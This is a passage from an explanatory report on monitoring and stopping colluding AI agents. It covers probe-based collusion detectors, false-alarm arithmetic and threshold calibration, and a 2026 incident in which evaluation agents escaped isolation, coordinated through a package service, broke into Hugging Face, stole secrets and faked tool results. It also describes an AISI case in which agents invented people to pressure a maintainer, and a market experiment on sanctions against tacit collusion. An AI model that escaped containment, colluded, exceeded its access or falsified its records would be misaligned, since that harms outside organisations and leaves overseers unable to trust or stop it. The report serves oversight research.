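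Much of that lead comes from instructions that are missing from the public record but would be in an operator's own logs. Simple word counts on the agents' private instructions and messages detected 49% of the attempts, and a language model that read the prompts would probably recognise most of them.

### Agents that chose for themselves

The free-choice episodes are a better test of whether activations contain an agent's decision. All the selected agents have the same instructions, so a probe trained to separate those that joined from those that refused can't rely on differences in their instructions.

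This decision probe reached an AUROC of 0.98 on unseen scenarios and 0.93 at separating colluders from refusers in the main episodes. With the instructions removed, its AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the earlier probe. These results are reasonable evidence of a real signal. They also answer part of the objection to the removal test, since the shortened contexts did not make every probe fail.

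The probe is a weak alarm. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 19% of attempts, and 45% after Mohsin and Rahman added honest episodes to its training data. At a 0.1% rate, the retrained probe caught 24%. The worst false alarms came from agents that coordinated honestly, so the probe may partly detect that an agent agreed to something in private. With the strictest labels, increasing the number of examples of joining from 160 to 674 raised recall only from 10% to 14%.

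Raghav's experiment, in which one agent presses another for a secret, tests the same question without any instructions to collude. On test episodes with Qwen3-32B, a probe that ran just before each reply caught 82% of the leaks and flagged 5.5% of the calls in episodes where the agent kept the secret. But the scores didn't change when Raghav replayed leaks under a rule that allowed sharing, so the probe was detecting that a disclosure was coming, whether or not it broke a rule.

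### A goal trained into the weights

Mohsin and Rahman also reversed the removal test by giving agents a collusive goal that no prompt mentioned. They fine-tuned one version of the model on the replies of colluders, with the instructions taken out, and another on the replies of honest coordinators. They then gave every agent an honest prompt on ten new scenarios. In a pilot, agents with the collusive version voted for the worse option 96% of the time, and agents with the honest version never did.

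The probe trained with look-alikes separated the two versions with an AUROC of 0.995, and the decision probe with 0.93. Both also worked on messages the agents wrote before any colluder had publicly argued for the worse option (0.99 and 0.89). So the probes can respond to something other than instructions in a prompt.

It is less clear what the detectors respond to. The fine-tuning may have left traces of how colluders write, and a probe could detect those traces without detecting a goal. A stricter test used only 133 messages, all from before the colluders had argued for the worse option, even in private. On these messages, the decision probe's AUROC fell to 0.67, and its confidence interval reached 0.5, which is chance level.

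Another experiment suggests that the model uses at least part of what the probe detects. Erasing the probe's direction from colluders' activations reduced their success rate from 41% to 26%, while erasing a random direction didn't lower it. Adding the probe's direction to refusers' activations didn't make them collude. Mohsin and Rahman's interpretation is that the probes mostly detect an active collusive goal that the agent hasn't refused, and that the decision to act contributes less. They say they haven't tested this directly.

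### Collusion in the open

All of this collusion came from instructions, or from fine-tuning on the replies of instructed agents. Mohsin and Rahman also ran their probe, without retraining, on episodes that Shi, Zhang and Yang had released, in which agents began to collude without instructions. The probe scored at chance (0.50). A word-count classifier reached 0.89, because the agents discussed the collusion openly in their channel.

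In Rose and colleagues' version of that set-up, by contrast, agents almost never mentioned coordinating. The two results may be compatible, because Rose and colleagues counted mentions in the agents' written justifications and reflections, and agents could agree on a deal in their messages without mentioning it in either. Either way, nobody has shown that a probe reliably detects collusion that a model develops by itself.

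Mohsin and Rahman list other limits. One person wrote all the scenarios, the largest model had 32 billion parameters, and nobody manually checked the episodes where an automatic audit disagreed with the labels. Recall also falls when agents know that a monitor is watching them.

### When detecting the instruction is enough

Detecting instructions is still useful when the threat is an instruction that shouldn't be there. For example, someone might hijack the billing team's reviewer through a poisoned file, in a system where the monitor can read the reviewer's activations but not its prompt. In the committee tests, an alarm set for this purpose caught 93% of attempts, usually in the round when the instructions arrived. The scan for the most suspicious subgroup identified exactly the agents that had received them. A flagged agent is worth investigating even if it refused to comply, because somebody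 still planted the instruction.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out a limit on this advantage. With fixed weights, a model's activations follow entirely from its input, so they contain no information that the full input lacks. Whoever computes the activations could in principle read the prompt instead. A probe still has practical benefits, because it takes little compute and a provider that may not store its customers' prompts might still be able to store the probe's scores. The limit doesn't apply to a goal in the weights, because no prompt contains it.

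Companies already use probes this way against prompt injection. Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic runs them on tool outputs in many of its products. In the layered design they describe, a fast first filter passes whatever it flags to a slower check. To reduce the false alarms, they added harmless twins of each attack to the training data, taken from the same point in the same task. In applications seen in training, false alarms on such twins fell from 80% to 17% (medians over six models). With a threshold set on normal traffic, the new probe still caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but the share of attacks it caught varied by model.

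### Ten collusive runs in 100,000

Whether an alarm is usable depends heavily on how rare collusion is. If $b$ is the share of runs that involve collusion, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

Suppose an operator handles 100,000 runs a day and 10 of them are collusive. The probes from the committee tests would then produce these results each day:

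| Probe | Recall | False-alarm rate | Collusive runs caught | False alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision probe | 45% | 1% | 4.5 | 1,000 | 1 in 223 |
| Decision probe, stricter threshold | 24% | 0.1% | 2.4 | 100 | 1 in 43 |
| Trained with look-alikes | 86% | 1% | 8.6 | 1,000 | 1 in 117 |
| Trained with look-alikes, stricter threshold | 70% | 0.1% | 7.0 | 100 | 1 in 15 |

At ten minutes per alarm, the decision probe's 1% threshold would take 167 hours of review a day and find four or five cases. The stricter threshold would take 17 hours and find two or three. The better results in the last two rows apply only if real collusion resembles the instructed kind. If a probe detects real collusion no better than chance, a 1% threshold would catch one case every ten days.

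Published precision figures often come from test sets with a far higher share of bad runs than is likely in deployment. *StepShield* (2026), a study of when to intervene against misbehaving agents, calculates that 60% of its best monitor's alerts are correct when 8.1% of runs are bad. If only 10 of 100,000 daily runs were bad, the same monitor would raise about 5,600 false alarms a day, and only about one in 590 alerts would be correct.

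*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) recommends using such monitors to rank runs for human review. Ranking helps if real cases score higher than false alarms, but they may not. According to *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026), between 39% and 58% of the alarms from mainstream agent-safety monitors were for safe runs, and these false alarms often had scores similar to those of true alarms.

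A second check can remove many false alarms, but only if it adds information. Raghav halted an agent only when a probe and a text monitor, both given the same input, flagged it. At the same level of false alarms, the best pairing caught 9 of 38 leaking episodes, while the probe alone caught 10. A check on the drafted reply, or a person with access to other records, would be more likely to help.

The calculation also assumes one decision per run. If a monitor checks every model call with a 1% false-alarm rate and the errors are independent, a billing task with 30 calls has a $1 - 0.99^{30} \approx 26\%$ chance of at least one false alarm. Real errors tend to cluster, which lowers this chance slightly. At Raghav's nominal 5% rate per call, independent errors would have flagged 69% of the episodes where the agent held out, but 59% were flagged.

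### Why thresholds don't carry over

Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe on one of their two tasks and applied it to the other with the same threshold. The probe still ranked runs accurately, with AUROCs of 0.99 and 0.97. But the threshold, which was set for 1% false alarms, produced 2.5% on code review and 4.0% on the committee task. The operator with 100,000 runs a day would get 2,500 or 4,000 false alarms a day instead of 1,000.

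This happens because a new task can raise all the scores without changing their order. If honest scores follow a bell curve, an upward shift of 0.37 standard deviations turns 1% into 2.5%, and a shift of 0.58 turns it into 4%. AUROC doesn't change when every score moves by the same amount.

Gao found larger errors in tests of agents that had just read an injected instruction. Two monitors with thresholds meant for 10% false alarms produced 19% and 20%. Another had an AUROC of 0.92, yet at a threshold meant for 5% it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. (By Gao's own standard, 38 cases were slightly too few for a firm conclusion.)

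The remedy is to set the threshold again on honest runs from the new task, which requires no examples of collusion. It does require enough runs. Suppose the operator uses the highest score among $m$ independent honest runs as the threshold. If the true false-alarm rate at that score were above $\alpha$, the chance of seeing no higher score in $m$ runs would be less than $(1-\alpha)^m$. To keep this chance below 5%, the operator needs

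$$m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

That gives 59 runs for a 5% false-alarm rate, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. NARCBench's 36 honest Transfer runs are too few even for 5%.

The operator must also be fairly sure that the sampled runs are honest. If 10 in 100,000 runs are collusive, a sample of 2,995 has about a one-in-four chance of containing at least one. A single high-scoring collusive run would then set the threshold, and others like it would go undetected. With a larger sample, the operator can set the threshold at a lower-ranked score, so one bad run matters less.

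### Checks for a fair test

Mohsin and Rahman turn their controls into a protocol for testing collusion monitors, including those that only read text:

| Check | Mistake it exposes |
|---|---|
| Score every attempt, before the outcome | The monitor only reads the result |
| Include agents that receive the instructions and refuse | It flags anyone who received them |
| Remove the instructions and score the same messages again | It depends on the instructions or on a refusal note |
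| Compare agents that had the same prompt and chose differently | It responds to the prompt and ignores the choice |
| Train a classifier on message length and position alone | The test is solvable without the model |
| Measure how much the public record gives away | A probe gets credit for beating text monitors that had nothing to find |
| Test a goal that no prompt contains | It works only on instructed agents |
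| Report recall at 1% and 0.1% false alarms, with enough honest runs | A high AUROC hides a useless alarm |
| Set thresholds on unseen wordings and on each new task | The real false-alarm rate is higher than the stated one |

Other experiments suggest a few additions to the test. Raghav's replayed leaks show the need for pairs in which the same act is allowed in one case and forbidden in the other. Every comparison should also include a text classifier trained on the same labels, since it came close to the probe's AUROC of 0.98 in Raghav's tests and beat the probe where agents colluded openly. Gao would have the test count false alarms per task, because reviewers have to deal with them. Collusion that nobody instructed would be the hardest to add, because researchers have few recorded cases and may not agree on which of them count, as with the agents that approved work they couldn't check.

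## The limits of watching without the power to stop

A correct alarm prevents harm only if someone reads it, works out what it means and acts on it. Acting requires the authority and the means to pause, block or undo what a monitor flags. In the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI's staff and monitoring tools noticed signs of trouble several times over eight weeks. Only the last of these alarms led OpenAI to stop the agents for good.

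### Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the most its models could do. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. But Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through an internal package service between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents that had used the service this way for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

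According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. One cause was tasks that may be impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

The agents already knew how to produce the answers by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, because they believed it would disqualify any answer they hadn't obtained in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's version of the scorer did not check for this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

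### Eight weeks of signals

| Date | Signal | Who or what noticed it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using a message board, and agents on the internet without permission | An internal team | None that OpenAI describes |
| 27 June | Agents probing other machines on the research network | A cybersecurity monitoring tool | Responders linked the activity to an ExploitGym run and a message board, and on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
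| 5 July | An outage of the package service, then signs that someone had taken it over | A monitoring alert, then responders | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 16 July | A break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which announced it publicly | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data |
| 19 July | Unusual use of the package service's accounts | The cybersecurity monitoring tool | Responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours later |
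| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' saved files | Responders | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym entirely |

On 27 June, responders knew that agents were leaving each other messages and using the package service to reach further into the network. It took them until 5 July to discover that agents had also gained administrator rights over that service on 26 June. They found out because the agents' heavy traffic had crashed the service, so quieter agents might have kept their access for longer.

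The rebuild cleared the message board, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July and had a new board by that afternoon.

OpenAI's list of key events has no alert between 8 and 19 July, a period that includes the whole attack on Hugging Face. Nothing OpenAI did in response to an alarm ended the attack. Many of the agents' runs stopped at the start of 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access the next day. OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week after it happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face noticed the attack first, through what its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes as AI-assisted detection.

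By 19 July the agents had turned to OpenAI's own systems. According to OpenAI's log, the alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43 the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. Early on 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

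Later that day they found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and that OpenAI's server name had appeared in its own investigation. Until the two companies compared records, neither had enough evidence to identify the attacker.

The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, as did the start of the attack on Hugging Face. Neither company blames the weekend timing, but Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder "in minutes, any day of the week".

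### Four ways a warning can fail

OpenAI already had monitors reading models' chains of thought in many training runs and in most of its internal coding agents. The monitors did not run on these evaluations, so they missed the agents' blunt reasoning.

On 5 July, the people in charge of the response dealt with a compromised piece of software by closing a known route to administrator rights and rebuilding the service, but they did not recognize the message board or its significance. On 17 July, OpenAI knew about the break-in at Hugging Face and contacted the company as a possible victim.

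The team that noticed the board and the internet access in late May had the two most important facts, but these didn't reach the leaders who handled the July outage. The decision of 27 June is harder to classify, because the responders correctly identified how the agents were communicating but advised that the run could continue. OpenAI doesn't explain that advice. One possible reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to hack things, so an agent probing a network may have looked like part of the exercise.

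Responders acted too late on the alert of 19 July, which arrived two hours and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets. The responders investigated it and eventually stopped the runs, but by then the agents had also gained control of part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure.

The rebuild of 5 and 6 July doesn't fit neatly under any of these headings. OpenAI acted within a day of the outage, but fixed the software and then let the same kind of agents back in. More monitoring could have solved only the problem of signals that nobody saw, because the other failures happened after a person or a tool had already noticed something. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and says in its summary, published the same day, that they "should have".

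### A faster response to a late alarm

A second incident that month shows the difference between the time it takes to notice a problem and the time it takes to respond. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking evaluation in which AISI ran seven models 122 times with internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. An agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

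On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert, whereas OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin doing so on 19 July. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and for up to three days the main obstacle was the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI says that real-time monitoring of the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and it is now introducing this.

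The comparison is rough. In Scientific American, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that people have lumped these incidents together although they involved different failures. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so its responders didn't have to work out how the agents had got out.

### Whether the records were reliable

The agents also tried to falsify the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found faked tool results in 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they evaluated. All were small tests that a reader could easily spot, such as a command that should have returned one word but returned another. The researchers could not rule out having missed subtler cases.

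OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This seems to contradict the 7% figure, since the investigators were reading OpenAI's own transcripts. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI means that no agent changed a log after it was written, because an unaltered log can still mislead if it records a false result. OpenAI may also have meant different logs from the ones the investigators read. The investigators' report can't settle this, because they hadn't seen OpenAI's report when they published theirs, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their work.

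If a transcript contains a harmless command that never ran, the monitor will score it as harmless whether the agent edited the log or faked the result. Comparing the transcript with the operating system's record could expose both.

The evidence is also weaker for the days after 13 July, when the investigators' data ends. Wijk and colleagues saw no agent successfully edit an existing transcript before then, but they note that the agents later gained deeper access to OpenAI's systems and may have succeeded. On 19 July, agents read secrets that included credentials for the sensors of the cybersecurity monitoring tool that had raised the alarm that day. OpenAI doesn't report any interference with the tool.

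### OpenAI's new rules for alarms

Since the incident, OpenAI has required chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The target is for the monitors to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of flagging concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

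On 27 June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe, they would have had to stop the run unless they could show that the alarm was false. They could not have shown that, because the agents really were probing the network. On 19 July, if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe and a page had gone out immediately, the deadline would have been 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

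Half an hour can still be too long. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, agents first extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server. Within 26 minutes, they had posted working credentials on the message board for hundreds of others to use. OpenAI is therefore building software that would end an evaluation if nobody answers the page quickly, and it eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous in severe cases. It is also developing a way to halt evaluations across the company by type of agent or task, and clearer rules about who may stop a run and who may restart it.

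OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. It made this judgement in hindsight, after studying the incident and improving the monitors' recall for the kinds of behaviour involved, so it has partly tested them on the cases used to improve them. It gives no false-alarm rate and hasn't said how the monitors perform on schemes they were not adjusted for. Someone must also decide how to respond to a page. The alert of 27 June reached its responders two weeks before the breach and changed nothing.

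Although the incident left customer data untouched, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. The June logs that nobody acted on could become evidence of what the company knew.

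### A market with and without sanctions

One incident can't show how much difference enforcement makes, because nobody can rerun it with other rules. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison in a simulated Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language-model agent told to maximise its long-run profit, make the same two products. The agents can't message each other, but they see past prices, quantities, profits and market shares. They can collude tacitly by dividing the market so that each firm dominates one product.

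The experiment measures this division in two ways. Concentration is the sum of the squared market shares for a product,

$$H = \sum_i s_i^2,$$

which is 0.5 if two firms split the sales equally and 0.82 if they split them 90 to 10. Specialisation measures how unevenly a firm spreads its output over the two products. Both then become an excess over the level that competing firms with the same costs would reach:

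$$\text{excess} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{competitive}}{\text{competitive}}.$$

If the competitive value of $H$ is 0.5, the 90–10 split has an excess of $0.32/0.5 = 0.64$. The two excesses determine each run's tier, from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). An excess concentration above 0.5 is enough for tier 3, and one above 0.8 is enough for tier 4.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three sets of rules:

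- With no rules, the agents just pursued profit.
- With stated prohibitions, each prompt banned collusion and market division, and warned that the agents' communications and decisions "may be monitored".
- With sanctions, a program checked the public market data each round for signs of division. It could issue warnings, fine a firm between 35% and 100% of a round's profit (with a minimum of $200), or suspend it. Firms could regain good standing by competing again.

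They tested each set of rules in 90 runs, 15 for each of six pairings of models. Three of the pairings mixed models from different companies.

| Average or share over 90 runs | No rules | Stated prohibitions | Rules with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

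The prohibitions made little difference on average, and their effect varied by model. The average tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast ran both firms, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with GPT-5 Mini. Sanctions reduced the average tier in all six pairings. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, with at least one sanction in 81 of the 90 runs. The first sanction took effect around round five on average.

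### Why detection alone doesn't deter

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the result with a condition for deterrence. Let $\Delta\pi$ be the extra profit per round from collusion, $p$ the probability that the evidence triggers a sanction, and $S$ the expected loss from that sanction. A firm that cares only about profit has no reason to collude if

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi.$$

If collusion brings in an extra $200 a round and $p$ is 0.5, the sanction has to cost at least $400. A monitor that can only watch has $S = 0$, so the left side is zero even if the monitor detects every case. The condition is somewhat too lenient because it compares the sanction with only one round's gain. If the monitor needs five rounds of evidence, the firm has already gained $1,000, and the sanction would have to cost at least $2,000.

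The experiment doesn't directly test watching without enforcement. In the prohibition runs, agents were warned about monitoring but never told that a monitor had noticed anything. In the sanction runs, each firm also received a notice every round that gave its status and advised it to diversify its production. Some of the improvement could come from that repeated advice, and a fourth group of runs, with the notices but no fines, would have shown how much.

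The agents may also have learned to avoid the measurements. The program imposed sanctions for concentration and specialisation, the same two quantities used to measure the experiment's success. Total profit is a partial check, and it fell by 16%, but fines account for some of that. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that agents might game fixed thresholds, and that a market with two firms leaves out much of real competition. They don't report how many sanctions hit firms that were competing normally.

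Prompts may also work better in other settings, which is a reason not to conclude from one market game that stated rules are useless. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could drop by a factor of over 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. The test changed both at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the written instructions.

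A more serious objection is that sanctions can encourage concealment. The ExploitGym agents believed that the scorer would disqualify cheats, so many of them looked for ways to falsify their transcripts. Their belief was wrong, but it affected their behaviour as a real penalty might have. This fits Motwani and colleagues' argument that punishing only visible collusion rewards agents for hiding it. In the Cournot market, the evidence was the quantities each firm had sold, which an agent couldn't fake. An operator should therefore base penalties on records that the agents can't write to. Pausing a run has the advantage of working even on an agent that doesn't care about penalties.

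### The case for only observing

Stopping agents early limits what an operator can learn about them. Wijk and colleagues could reconstruct how agents recruited each other and divided up work because the runs had continued for days and OpenAI had kept the transcripts. If a monitor had halted the first agent that posted a message, the operator would have known only about one odd request for help. Intervening can also push agents into a channel that is harder to read, as happened after the July rebuild, when the agents switched from files to directory names.

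Observation also helps calibrate the monitor. Suppose it flags 100 runs of the billing team because two agents have discussed skipping tests. If the operator lets the runs continue, 80 of the pairs may never act on the idea, like the agents in *Colosseum* that planned to collude but didn't. If the monitor pauses all 100, the operator can't see how many pairs would have skipped tests, and so can't tell whether the threshold is too strict.

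The third argument concerns wrongful stops. Let $q$ be the chance that an alarm is real, $H$ the harm that a pause would prevent and $C$ the cost of pausing an honest run. A pause is worthwhile on average if

$$qH > (1-q)\,C.$$

One in 117 of the committee probe's alarms would be real, so pausing on an alarm is justified only if the harm prevented is more than 116 times the harm done by a wrongful pause. At the stricter threshold, one alarm in 15 would be real, and the harm prevented has to be more than 14 times as large. Preventing a customer list from leaking easily justifies a pause at either threshold, but stopping an agent from approving a colleague's code slightly too quickly probably doesn't.

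When an operator watches without intervening, the harm goes ahead. Some of it falls on outsiders such as Hugging Face, who gain nothing from the operator's better data. An operator can keep much of the benefit at lower risk by letting flagged runs continue only in a closed copy of the system, with invented customer records and no outside connections. However, agents may notice the difference and behave better there, and the incident showed that a closed environment may not stay closed.

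### The case for automatic pauses

Speed is the main reason to let software stop the agents. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents went from running commands on one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours, mostly on a Saturday. Even AISI's quick response took about an hour. A program can pause a run in seconds, without waiting for an on-call engineer to decide whether an odd result during a hacking test is worth waking a manager for.

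A pause is also easier to undo than a shutdown. If the software saves the agents' state, an honest team can resume where it stopped, and an investigator gets a copy of the evidence. Suppose an operator handles 100,000 one-hour runs a day, and its monitor wrongly pauses 1,000 of them for half an hour each. The honest agents lose 500 hours, or 0.5% of the total running time. Reviewing the alarms takes the same staff time whether or not the runs are paused. But these figures assume that reviewers keep up. If they can clear only 800 alarms a day, the queue grows by 200 paused runs daily, and someone will soon be tempted to release runs without reviewing them.

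Some tasks can't safely stop in the middle. An agent stopped while moving customer accounts between two databases might leave half of them in each, so the software should wait for a safe point or block only the next risky action.

Agents can also exploit automatic pauses. Coder A could get rid of a strict reviewer by sending it text that makes the reviewer's next reply look suspicious, and the monitor would remove the one honest agent. Colluders that can see which messages lead to a pause can learn to avoid sending them. An agent trying to finish its task also has a reason to disable whatever might stop it, so the controls need to sit on machines and accounts that the agents can't reach.

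Files and accounts that agents leave behind can still be used after those agents are paused. According to OpenAI, on 19 July agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had stored in the package service and used it to regain administrator rights. Some agents in AISI's evaluation benefited similarly from reusing an earlier agent's accounts. To interrupt a group, an operator has to stop its runs, freeze its shared files and cancel its credentials.

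The operator can respond differently to different alarms. The program in the Cournot market usually began with a warning, and it rejected 244 requests for suspension because the signs of coordination hadn't lasted long enough. Waiting was reasonable in that market because one more round of collusion did little harm, but it would have been a poor rule on 11 July, when the credentials spread in 26 minutes.

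How long the operator can wait depends on when the harm becomes irreversible. If at 11:31 coder B schedules a nightly upload of customer records, a person who gets the alert has until the evening to cancel it, and the agents can keep working until then. If B starts the upload immediately, the records could be sent before anyone opens the alert. To prevent that, the operator needs software that holds the upload until someone has checked it.
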